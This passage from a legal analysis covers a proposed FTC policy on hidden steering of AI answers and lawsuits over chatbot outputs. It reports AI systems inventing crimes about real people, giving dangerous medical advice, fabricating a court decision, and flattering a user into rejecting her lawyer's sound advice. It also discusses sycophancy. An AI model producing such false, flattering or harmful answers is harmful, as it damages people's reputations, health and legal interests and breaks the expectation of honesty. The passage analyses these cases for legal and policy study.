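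The remaining argument is obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that state laws push developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully, and so make deception more likely. Moriarty doubts that this would succeed, since the Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The draft states only that federal law preempts state law "to the extent" of a conflict, and does not show that any particular state law conflicts.

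Colorado is a weak example because its repealed law had little to do with how a chatbot answers a factual question. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the law's main duty applied only where an AI system was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. According to Moriarty, the replacement law measures bias by existing state and federal civil rights laws.

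Another problem for the FTC is that the document is a policy statement, which cannot bind companies or displace state law. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading. To create a binding national duty, the FTC would have to use the much slower procedure that Congress set for its consumer protection rules.

### Support, whole and partial

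The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, welcomed the proposal and asked the FTC to extend it. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD worries about foreign governments such as Russia's and China's, whose state media publish a great deal of free text that AI models learn from or retrieve. FDD reports that its own research found state-aligned outlets overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. It wants developers to keep records of their main data sources and to label answers that rely heavily on an adversary's media.

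Such a label has an advantage, because nobody has to decide whether the foreign source is right. But FDD's example doesn't fit the FTC's theory very well, because the developer has no hidden aim. It has only failed to notice, or to mention, that someone else is trying to influence its model. FDD is in effect asking for a duty to disclose sources, which would cover many more answers than a duty to disclose objectives.

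Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to early 2021, gave the proposal more qualified support. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), he agrees that the usual Section 5 rules on motive and disclaimers apply to AI companies. He would keep and expand the exemption for hallucinations. He also agrees that people who use AI for important decisions should know when its designers had a materially different objective.

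Sayyed argues that the FTC lacks sufficient proof. Its 1983 statement on deception requires evidence, such as consumer surveys, when an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. In the new proposal, the FTC skips this step and infers a single promise for the whole industry from several companies' slogans, many of which he considers puffery. The 90% figure is not a substitute, because it shows only that people trust the answers, and they might do so while fully expecting the developer to have balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone. For its claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts, the FTC relies on one news report about an employee's remarks.

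The International Center for Law & Economics found the same weakness when it reviewed what the major AI providers tell their customers, and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement. Moriarty adds an FTC precedent. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors whose fuel could spurt out and burn people, the agency's staff argued that offering a product for sale implies that it is basically safe. The commissioners refused to call the company's silence about the danger deception, because the concept would then have almost no limits. They treated it as an unfair practice instead, which requires proof of substantial injury. The 2026 draft takes no position on unfairness, so its theory depends entirely on the implied promise.

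### Objections to the standard itself

Groups from across the political spectrum opposed the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight allied groups urged the FTC to withdraw it. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, did the same in *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (WLF, 2026), warning of harm to free speech and innovation.

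Several critics argue that every model is steered. The fullest version of this argument is in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), which those two advocacy groups filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Developers use further training, often on human ratings, to turn a program that predicts likely words into one that answers questions. Someone has to choose the raters and decide what they should reward. No stage of this process produces a purely factual model that the developer could then tamper with.

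This describes the technology correctly, and it makes words like "suppression" and "distortion" look naive. It is weaker as an objection to a deception rule. Sausage has no natural recipe either, but a butcher who advertises pork and sells horse still deceives his customers. The FTC needs to show only that what a company built differs from what it led people to expect.

A more damaging problem is that "best output" often has no definite meaning. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. No enforcer could show that one list was worse than the other. Sayyed makes the same point about marriage advice and persuasive essays, though he accepts that accuracy is a meaningful benchmark for factual questions.

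ZwillGen observes that sycophancy makes the problem worse. A developer who trains sycophancy out of a model gives users more accurate answers but less of what they seem to want. The FTC's test refers to both users' objectives and accuracy, but includes no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

The critics mainly fear that the FTC would end up judging contested questions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. A later FTC with different politics could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science. The Cato Institute notes that the FTC made a very similar argument to Apple News in February 2026, warning that the app's choice of stories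 might deceive readers.

The FTC's choice of examples adds to this suspicion. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective just as surely as an answer that reflects a developer's views on equality. Sayyed notes that the FTC exempts certain safety limits without analyzing what users expect, while all its examples of wrongdoing lean the same way politically. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that it is policing misleading commercial claims and leaving editorial judgment alone. That reply would be more convincing if the draft included even one commercial example, such as the referral fee.

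### A narrower rule

Sayyed proposes eight revisions that together would make the document much more modest. The FTC would look at what each company had promised, and would need evidence of what its customers understood. It would treat all hidden aims alike, or explain with evidence why some are different. It would confine itself to what somebody can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted required sources, or avoided prohibited data. It would also drop the preemption claim.

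Such a rule would avoid most of the objections. It would judge a system against the company's promise, so it would need neither an unsteered baseline nor a "best output" for questions of taste or judgment. A developer who corrected the default estimate from 20% to 12% would not have broken a promise of accuracy. Officials would still examine how a company trained its model, but they would not have to decide the right answer on vaccines or history. The FTC could still act against the hidden referral fee if it showed that users expect impartial recommendations, which shouldn't be hard.

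A narrower rule would not stop a politically minded agency from investigating only the companies it dislikes, and it would reward companies for promising less, as the cases on advertised accuracy rates already do. ZwillGen thinks the existing substantiation requirement is enough, but that requirement has the same gap.

Required disclosures could fill part of the gap. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law might require developers to publish factual information, including their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. Publishing them would reveal an instruction such as "recommend our partner's loans", but it would not reveal the same preference if the developer had produced it through training, because the prompt would contain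 no such instruction.

The FTC can already demand companies' internal records for a general study of an industry, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Sayyed suggests that it do so before finalising the proposal, to find out what companies promise, what their customers expect, and whether the hidden steering the proposal describes is happening.

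## Defamation suits over false statements by chatbots

The FTC's proposal would not cover ordinary hallucinations, and it would protect only a company's customers. Most defamation suits over chatbots are about hallucinations, and the people who bring them may never have used the product. They sue because a chatbot's answer to someone else's question included a false claim that they had committed a crime or fraud.

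A claimant in the United States generally has to prove four things:

- a false statement of fact about the claimant
- publication, which in law means only that the statement reached at least one other person
- fault, meaning at least negligence for a private person and actual malice for a public figure
- harm, usually to reputation

Companies sued over a criminal record that their chatbot invented usually argue that nobody would read the answer as a statement of fact, given the warnings around it. They rarely argue that the record is true.

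Publication needs only one reader other than the claimant, so a private chat can be enough. However, OpenAI argued early in its first defamation case that ChatGPT's output was not publication at all, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A man who asks a chatbot about himself and gets a horrifying answer has not shown that anyone else saw it, and the next person to ask may get a different one. The company holds the records of who received which answer, so he may be unable to prove publication until a court orders the company to hand them over.

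Fault is harder to prove, because no employee normally sees an answer before the user does. Some states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, while others, such as Tennessee, require evidence of an injured reputation, humiliation or emotional distress.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He already had a copy of the complaint and a press release about it. The law firm summary Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) and an article from a Washington think tank, AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), describe what he did next:

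1. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.
2. He gave ChatGPT a link to the same complaint. It replied that it could not access the internet or read documents.
3. He tried the link twice more and eventually got a summary.
4. He asked for news reports about the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before SAF filed the suit.

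The summary described a nonexistent lawsuit in which SAF accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling its money while he was its treasurer and chief financial officer. The real complaint alleged political harassment by the attorney general, and Walters was not a party to it. Riehl was well placed to notice the mistake because he sat on SAF's board and was a longtime friend of Walters, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He determined within about 90 minutes that the summary was false.

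Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024, the court refused to dismiss the case (Ballard Spahr, 2024). On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT had just replied that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period in question, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot made things up. Cason added that Riehl had not believed the output. Dori, a lawyer who advises technology companies, notes that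 she also cited expert testimony that Riehl's prompting and his decision to ignore the warnings contributed to the false output.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters did not rebut this, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and had to prove actual malice. He could not do so without evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing this particular output was probably false.

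The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. That admission defeated the presumption of harm that normally applies to an accusation of crime. He also could not collect punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia requires.

In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman concludes that the suit was too weak to settle much. He also points out a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company that size more or less sets the practice and so will nearly always meet the standard, while smaller competitors might not. A claimant with a real loss and a competent expert would get past the damages ground and could at least contest negligence. Other companies most want to reuse the ground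 about meaning, because it would apply whatever the claimant had lost.

### A reader who believes the answer

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant. The chatbot searches the web and returns a confident summary, with links, that says the applicant embezzled from a previous employer. The employer believes it and hires someone else.

Part of Cason's reasoning does not apply here, because this reader did believe the statement. In some states her belief would not matter anyway. When Google relied on the Walters ruling in a Delaware case, the judge replied that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory.

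The employer also lacks most of the other reasons Riehl had to doubt what he read. Riehl had the real complaint and two replies from ChatGPT that were inconsistent with the summary, while the employer has nothing to compare the answer with, and the links make it look checked. The only remaining reason for doubt is the general notice that AI can make mistakes.

That notice shouldn't be enough by itself. If it were, lawsuits of this kind would be over, as Eric Goldman's blog observes. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be wrong" on every page would still have to answer for calling an innocent man an embezzler, because readers would go on believing most of what they read. Walters's lawyers argued similarly that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people expect research tools to give them facts. The FTC's figure on how rarely users check an answer supports this argument.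 On the media-law blog Inforrm, the London lawyer Nataly Tedone expects the assumption behind Cason's ruling to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

AEI defends the decision, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot produces. The court's reasoning about fault does reward companies for trying to reduce errors. But its reasoning about meaning rewards them only for warning users, so a company that had done nothing about hallucinations could rely on it too. Journalists are also the readers most likely to verify a chatbot's output. An employer has little reason to check, and an applicant may never learn why she wasn't hired.

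Later courts have been cautious about relying on warnings. James Keene, an author who says he was once an FBI operative, sued Google because its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) stated that he was serving a life sentence for killing three women. Google argued that the summaries were not statements of fact and pointed to its notice that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead, finding that the parties disputed whether any notice had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Cason's decision was a trial court ruling on unusually favourable facts, and no other judge has to follow it.

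### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that Google's AI tools had allegedly produced about him between 14 August and 17 October. They included accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and a shooting. Google has not claimed that any of them are true. According to Brittain (2025), reporting for Reuters, Google says that Starbuck misused its tools to make them hallucinate and that he has not named anyone who was misled.

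On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, Delaware judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true and ask whether winning is "possible", a word Adams used repeatedly. This test is easier to meet than the one federal courts apply.

To show publication, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about things they had read in Google's AI answers, and that his children and colleagues had seen false statements. He also cited an answer from the chatbot itself, that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the chatbot on this point while accusing it of fabrication on every other. Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favour that the chatbot was never right, and that it might conceivably track such numbers.

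She took the same approach to the most unusual part of the case. Starbuck is a public figure, so he needs evidence that people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His complaint quotes chatbot output describing a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. If that output were accurate, Google's conduct would be much worse than ignoring an error.

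The output would be good evidence only if the model could examine its own design, had found such a bias there, and had reported it correctly instead of following Starbuck's prompts. Adams spelled out these steps and declined to rule any of them out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wrote, she would not disregard it. She did not find that the model could inspect itself, or that Google had engineered anything.

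A chatbot's description of its own training is very poor evidence. The model generates text that fits the conversation, just as it did when it described an ex-wife Starbuck never had. It normally can't consult its developer's training records or executives' emails. A user who asks an assistant whether its makers are biased against him, after a long exchange about its errors, has strongly prompted it to say yes. The allegation matters because it helps Starbuck reach discovery, where he can demand Google's internal documents, which could show whether anybody tuned a model against him.

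Adams left most of the difficult questions open. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she took no position on that. She would not consider the disclaimers, because she had no evidence of their wording or of which users saw them. She didn't choose between Delaware and Tennessee law on damages, because Starbuck had alleged emotional distress, which was enough under both. Walters also got past a motion to dismiss, but he lost 16 months later.

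Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta six months before he sued Google. Meta's chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025) accused the company of refusing to correct the error. He later dropped the suit, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes. The two sides had settled in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on the claim.

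### What a company knows after a complaint

Starbuck's more promising evidence of malice is that he told Google about the problem. He posted about it on X in December 2023, tagging the company and its chief executive, and again in February 2024. A Google employee who corresponded with him later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. All 22 statements in the suit came after the letters, the last statement eleven weeks after the first letter.

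Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that notifying an AI company of an error can support a public figure's defamation claim. Actual malice is nearly impossible to prove for a new hallucination, because nobody at the company knows it exists. Once someone has reported a specific statement and shown that it is false, people at the company do know. If they could block the statement but let the software keep producing it, they are knowingly spreading a falsehood. On this view, a public figure's claim is strongest after notice, and the company doesn't have to build a perfect model, only to deal with errors it has been told about.

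The theory fits the existing rule well and would supply a person who had a way of knowing, which Walters lacked. But it raises at least three problems that the courts haven't resolved.

One question is whose knowledge counts. A claimant suing an organisation must "bring home" the knowledge to the people responsible for the publication. Google argued that letters to its lawyers didn't show what its engineers knew. Adams thought the legal department might be among those responsible for policing the output, and left the point for later. A company should not be able to avoid knowledge by sending complaints to people who can't act on them, though a strict reading of the rule would allow it.

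Another question is what the company has to know to be liable. After a complaint about one false story, a chatbot may invent a different one about the same person, which a newspaper doesn't normally do after a retraction. Nobody has shown the court what Starbuck's letters said. If they complained about invented sexual assaults and a model then invented a shooting, Google would have known only that its models tended to make up crimes and attribute them to him. Cason's ruling suggests that this wouldn't be enough, since she looked for awareness of the specific output. But this knowledge is far more specific than knowing that chatbots hallucinate, and a company whose chatbot kept answering questions about him with no extra check could fairly be called reckless.

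Keene's case is stronger here because Google allegedly repeated the same falsehood after he complained. He says that he complained twice in May 2025, when Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence, and that Google apologised privately and called it an unknown error. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that a summary on 15 June 2026 again described him as having a life sentence. Bot Mutiny reports that he too has to prove actual malice. Without internal documents, repetition after an apology is about the best evidence of knowledge he could have. Some of his newer examples are weaker, such as a summary calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever being one, but Google could argue that the word "kingpin" is loose exaggeration.

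The third problem is that a complaint can be wrong, since people who did commit fraud also complain to search engines. A denial from the subject has never been enough to show that a newspaper knew its story was false, and it shouldn't be enough to show that a chatbot company knew a statement was false either. Often, though, the company can easily check by looking for any source that supports the statement. If companies find even that too much work, they may prefer to block a name altogether.

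Holding companies liable only after they are notified of a false statement also doesn't protect people who don't know what a chatbot has said about them. A job applicant rejected because of a chatbot's answer can't complain about it if she has never seen it.

### Wolf River and the negligence route

A private claimant doesn't need to prove malice, and so doesn't need to show that the company had notice of the false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, sued Google in state court in 2025 because an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The summary included accusations that Wolf River misled customers about savings, used high-pressure sales tactics and hid fees in contracts. According to the complaint, no such lawsuit existed, and none of the sources that Google cited contained the claims.

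Google's AI had apparently confused Wolf River with other companies that had faced legal action. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes a cited document that did not mention Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

Volokh thinks the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial losses. His post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), quotes the complaint's example of a customer with a $150,000 contract who raised concerns about the supposed lawsuit in March 2025. Wolf River's chief executive assured the customer that the reports were false, but the customer cancelled anyway. The example includes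 both a loss and a reader who seems to have believed the summary, neither of which Walters could show.

Wolf River's total losses are harder to prove. In March 2025 it told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, or about 165 contracts at roughly $150,000 each. By June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The cancellations described in the complaint come to many hundreds of thousands of dollars. For the rest, Wolf River will have to show that customers it never heard from stayed away because of Google's summary, not because of the price of solar panels or a competitor's offer.

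A claimant also has to show negligence. After Walters, this means identifying a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Showing that the company released a model knowing that it would make mistakes is not enough. Volokh borrows the idea of defective design from product liability, where a claimant shows that a manufacturer could have made the product safer at a reasonable cost. He suggests, for example, that software could check whether a quotation appears in any real source before attributing it to someone.

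This is a better question for a court than what a model believed, because engineers can testify about it. It also suits AI Overviews better than the ChatGPT of 2023, because Riehl's chatbot had no document to check its summary against, while Google's summary came with citations. If Wolf River's account is right, a simple search for its name in the cited document would have revealed the problem. Keene similarly alleges that the summary cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, though the Wikipedia article did not mention one.

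Some errors would be harder to catch. A summary can name the right company and still get the facts wrong, and a second model used to check the first will also make mistakes. Google could also argue that checking every sentence about every business would be slow and expensive. A jury might accept that argument for a statement about opening hours, but a reasonable publisher makes an extra effort to check a claim that the attorney general is suing a named firm.

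No court has ruled on the merits of the case, including whether the summary was defamatory. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it.

### Reputation and data accuracy in Europe

German claimants have got results faster, partly because they have asked for less. In Germany, a claimant who seeks only an order against repeating a false statement doesn't have to prove fault or financial loss. American courts very rarely issue such an order before trial.

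The Munich judgment of June 2026 came from a case much like Wolf River's. People searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* explains that the AI summary confirmed the suggestion and listed subscription traps and poor customer service, because it had confused the publishers with other companies. According to ASIS International, the publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google had not corrected the summary. That demand would have been central to the case in an American court, but in Munich the publishers could win without proving what anyone at Google knew. Google announced within days that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

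In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had posted from its own account on the social network X that Campact, a German campaign group that relies on donations, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and banned the company from repeating it. Grok posts publicly from an account that xAI runs, so publication was hardly in doubt, and the order is a weaker guide to how courts would treat answers in private chats.

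A claimant like Walters would have a harder case in England. Since 2013, English law has required that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, and a statement read by one person who doesn't believe it will seldom meet that test. Tedone adds that English courts have yet to decide who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of an AI system's answer.

European data-protection law avoids several of these problems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Complainants don't have to show malice, financial loss or that anyone else read the statement. Someone who asks a chatbot about himself and gets a false answer can complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever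 is higher. The regulation protects only living people, so companies can't use it against falsehoods about themselves, and it would not have helped the Munich publishers.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's data protection regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, so a neighbour could easily have recognised him.

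Noyb's earlier complaint, made in Austria in April 2024, was that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. Such an error would not be defamatory anywhere, though it is inaccurate personal data under the GDPR. A newspaper or database can correct a wrong date, whereas OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date inside the model. It said it could filter what ChatGPT displayed about the person, but could not block only the date.

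## Liability for careless or unlicensed advice

Defamation law protects the people a chatbot's answer describes, but a user who loses money or health by believing the answer will usually have to sue for negligence. The best-known case of this kind was about the price of two airline tickets.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that gave the correct rule, that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to refund the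 difference.

Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which a customer must prove that:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
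- the customer reasonably relied on it
- the reliance caused a loss

Moffatt succeeded on every element and won C$650.88, the difference between the fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was just part of the website, and customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

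The decision is weak as a precedent. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a post to a mailing list of fellow private-law scholars, calls it "low-level" and only superficially reasoned. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt's chat was also before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used scripted answers. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

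The result is still hard to fault, because liability is easiest to justify when a deployer is answering its own customers. Air Canada wrote the fare rule, so it knew the right answer. It could have tested the chatbot on a fairly short list of policies, and it was selling the tickets in question. Even so, Moffatt might have lost a negligence claim in Iowa, where the rule in *Sain* excludes information that a business gives incidentally to another service. An airline's main service is flying people, so a consumer-law claim would probably work better than negligence there.

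### Malpractice without a client

A general-purpose assistant gives advice on matters its developer knows nothing about. The closest human comparison is a doctor or lawyer, and the claim against a careless one is malpractice. The claimant must show that she was the professional's client or patient, that the advice fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession, and that this caused her harm. (Duties of loyalty come on top of this.)

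The client relationship does not require a fee or a contract. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman asked a lawyer whether she and her husband could sue over his medical treatment. The lawyer said he didn't think they had a case. She never hired him, but she believed him and did not consult another lawyer until it was too late to sue. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award of about $650,000 against the lawyer and his firm.

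A person who describes her problem to a chatbot and gets a confident opinion is in much the same position as Togstad. But Togstad's lawyer was offering his professional judgment, and a chatbot's developer will point to terms of use that say the chatbot does not. A court would have to decide whether those terms outweigh a long conversation in which the chatbot gave the kind of advice they warned users not to rely on.

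Even if a duty exists, the standard of care is unclear. A court could compare the answer with what a competent doctor would have said, or compare the developer with other careful developers. The doctor's standard is much better for the claimant, because expert witnesses can describe it and the developer cannot lower it by pointing to its competitors.

The user also chose to ask the question and rely on the answer. She saw the warning and perhaps ignored contrary advice from people who knew her. Courts often reduce damages for this, and sometimes award none. This defense has limits, because people go to advisers when they cannot judge the answer themselves. A lawyer who told a client to "check important info" would still be liable for missing a deadline.

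### The Florida pastor

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out the allegations of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after two years of illness in which he says doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider, but later answers carried fewer such warnings. By mid-2025, the complaint alleges, the chatbot had diagnosed dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure), written him a recovery plan and advised him to stay in his recliner. It also allegedly suggested that his dizzy spells would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes.

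On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier he had asked the chatbot about tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot had described it as "not something dangerous". His doctors thought his immobility had probably brought on the clots.

Winters sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in July 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he brought eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and unauthorised practice of medicine. None of them is malpractice. His lawyer said in a statement, printed in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, that "if ChatGPT were a physician", it would be guilty of malpractice. OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. Both statements treat ChatGPT as something other than a physician, which rules out a malpractice claim, so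 the complaint measures OpenAI against a "reasonably prudent technology company" instead.

This version of the claim has some strength. Walters lost his defamation case partly because he could not name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Winters names several, such as fuller testing before release, prominent warnings about medical errors, and a hard stop when a conversation turns to medical care. He also has a severe physical injury and doctors who link it to what he did on the chatbot's advice. But he admits in the complaint that relatives urged him to get medical help. California courts divide responsibility by percentage, so if a jury found him 40% responsible for the harm, his damages would be cut by 40%.

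The case is at an early stage, and the court has grouped it with other ChatGPT suits. Two months before it was filed, the family of Sam Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* nevertheless reports that the later case is the first over a general chatbot's medical advice.

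Winters also argues that OpenAI broke California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. A California court would presume that OpenAI was careless if it broke the ban, the breach caused the injury, and the legislature meant the ban to protect people like the claimant from that kind of injury. OpenAI would then have to prove that it took care.

Courts have disagreed about whether a missing licence shows that a practitioner was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), an unlicensed chiropractor treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence did not show that he had treated her badly, and that she had to prove his lack of skill separately. The legislature later reversed the rule for unlicensed medicine. The court was right that a missing licence does not show whether the advice was wrong, but its reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot,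 because a patient has far more trouble investigating a chatbot's skill than a chiropractor's.

### Practising law without a licence

Licensing statutes forbid unqualified people to practise a profession, even if their advice is excellent. They therefore work differently from a truthfulness standard, although one reason for them is to protect clients from bad advice. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the state's rule as a protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts this history, including its less noble side. By the late 1800s lawyers faced competition from corporations doing legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

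The main test of these laws against a chatbot developer comes from an insurer. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he explained that she couldn't. The complaint by Nippon Life (2026) describes what followed:

1. She uploaded the lawyer's letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The answer was yes.
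2. She fired her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case.
3. A judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit.
4. She added Nippon to a second lawsuit and filed dozens more documents, one of which cited a decision that Nippon's lawyers could not find anywhere.

When those lawyers asked ChatGPT about the decision, it produced a summary of it.

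Nippon is suing OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and assisting an abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Dela Torre is not suing, and would find it hard to win if she did, because a legal malpractice claimant normally has to show that competent advice would have got her a better result, and her case was already over.

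OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to use. OpenAI added that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself, and that the judges in her cases could deal with bad filings. The motion was still pending in early October.

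The interference claim is the weakest. Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT was "aware" of the settlement because she had described it in the chat. Walters had the same problem, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the chat. Nippon replies that OpenAI monitors users' conversations, but automated monitoring of millions of chats does not show that an employee read this one.

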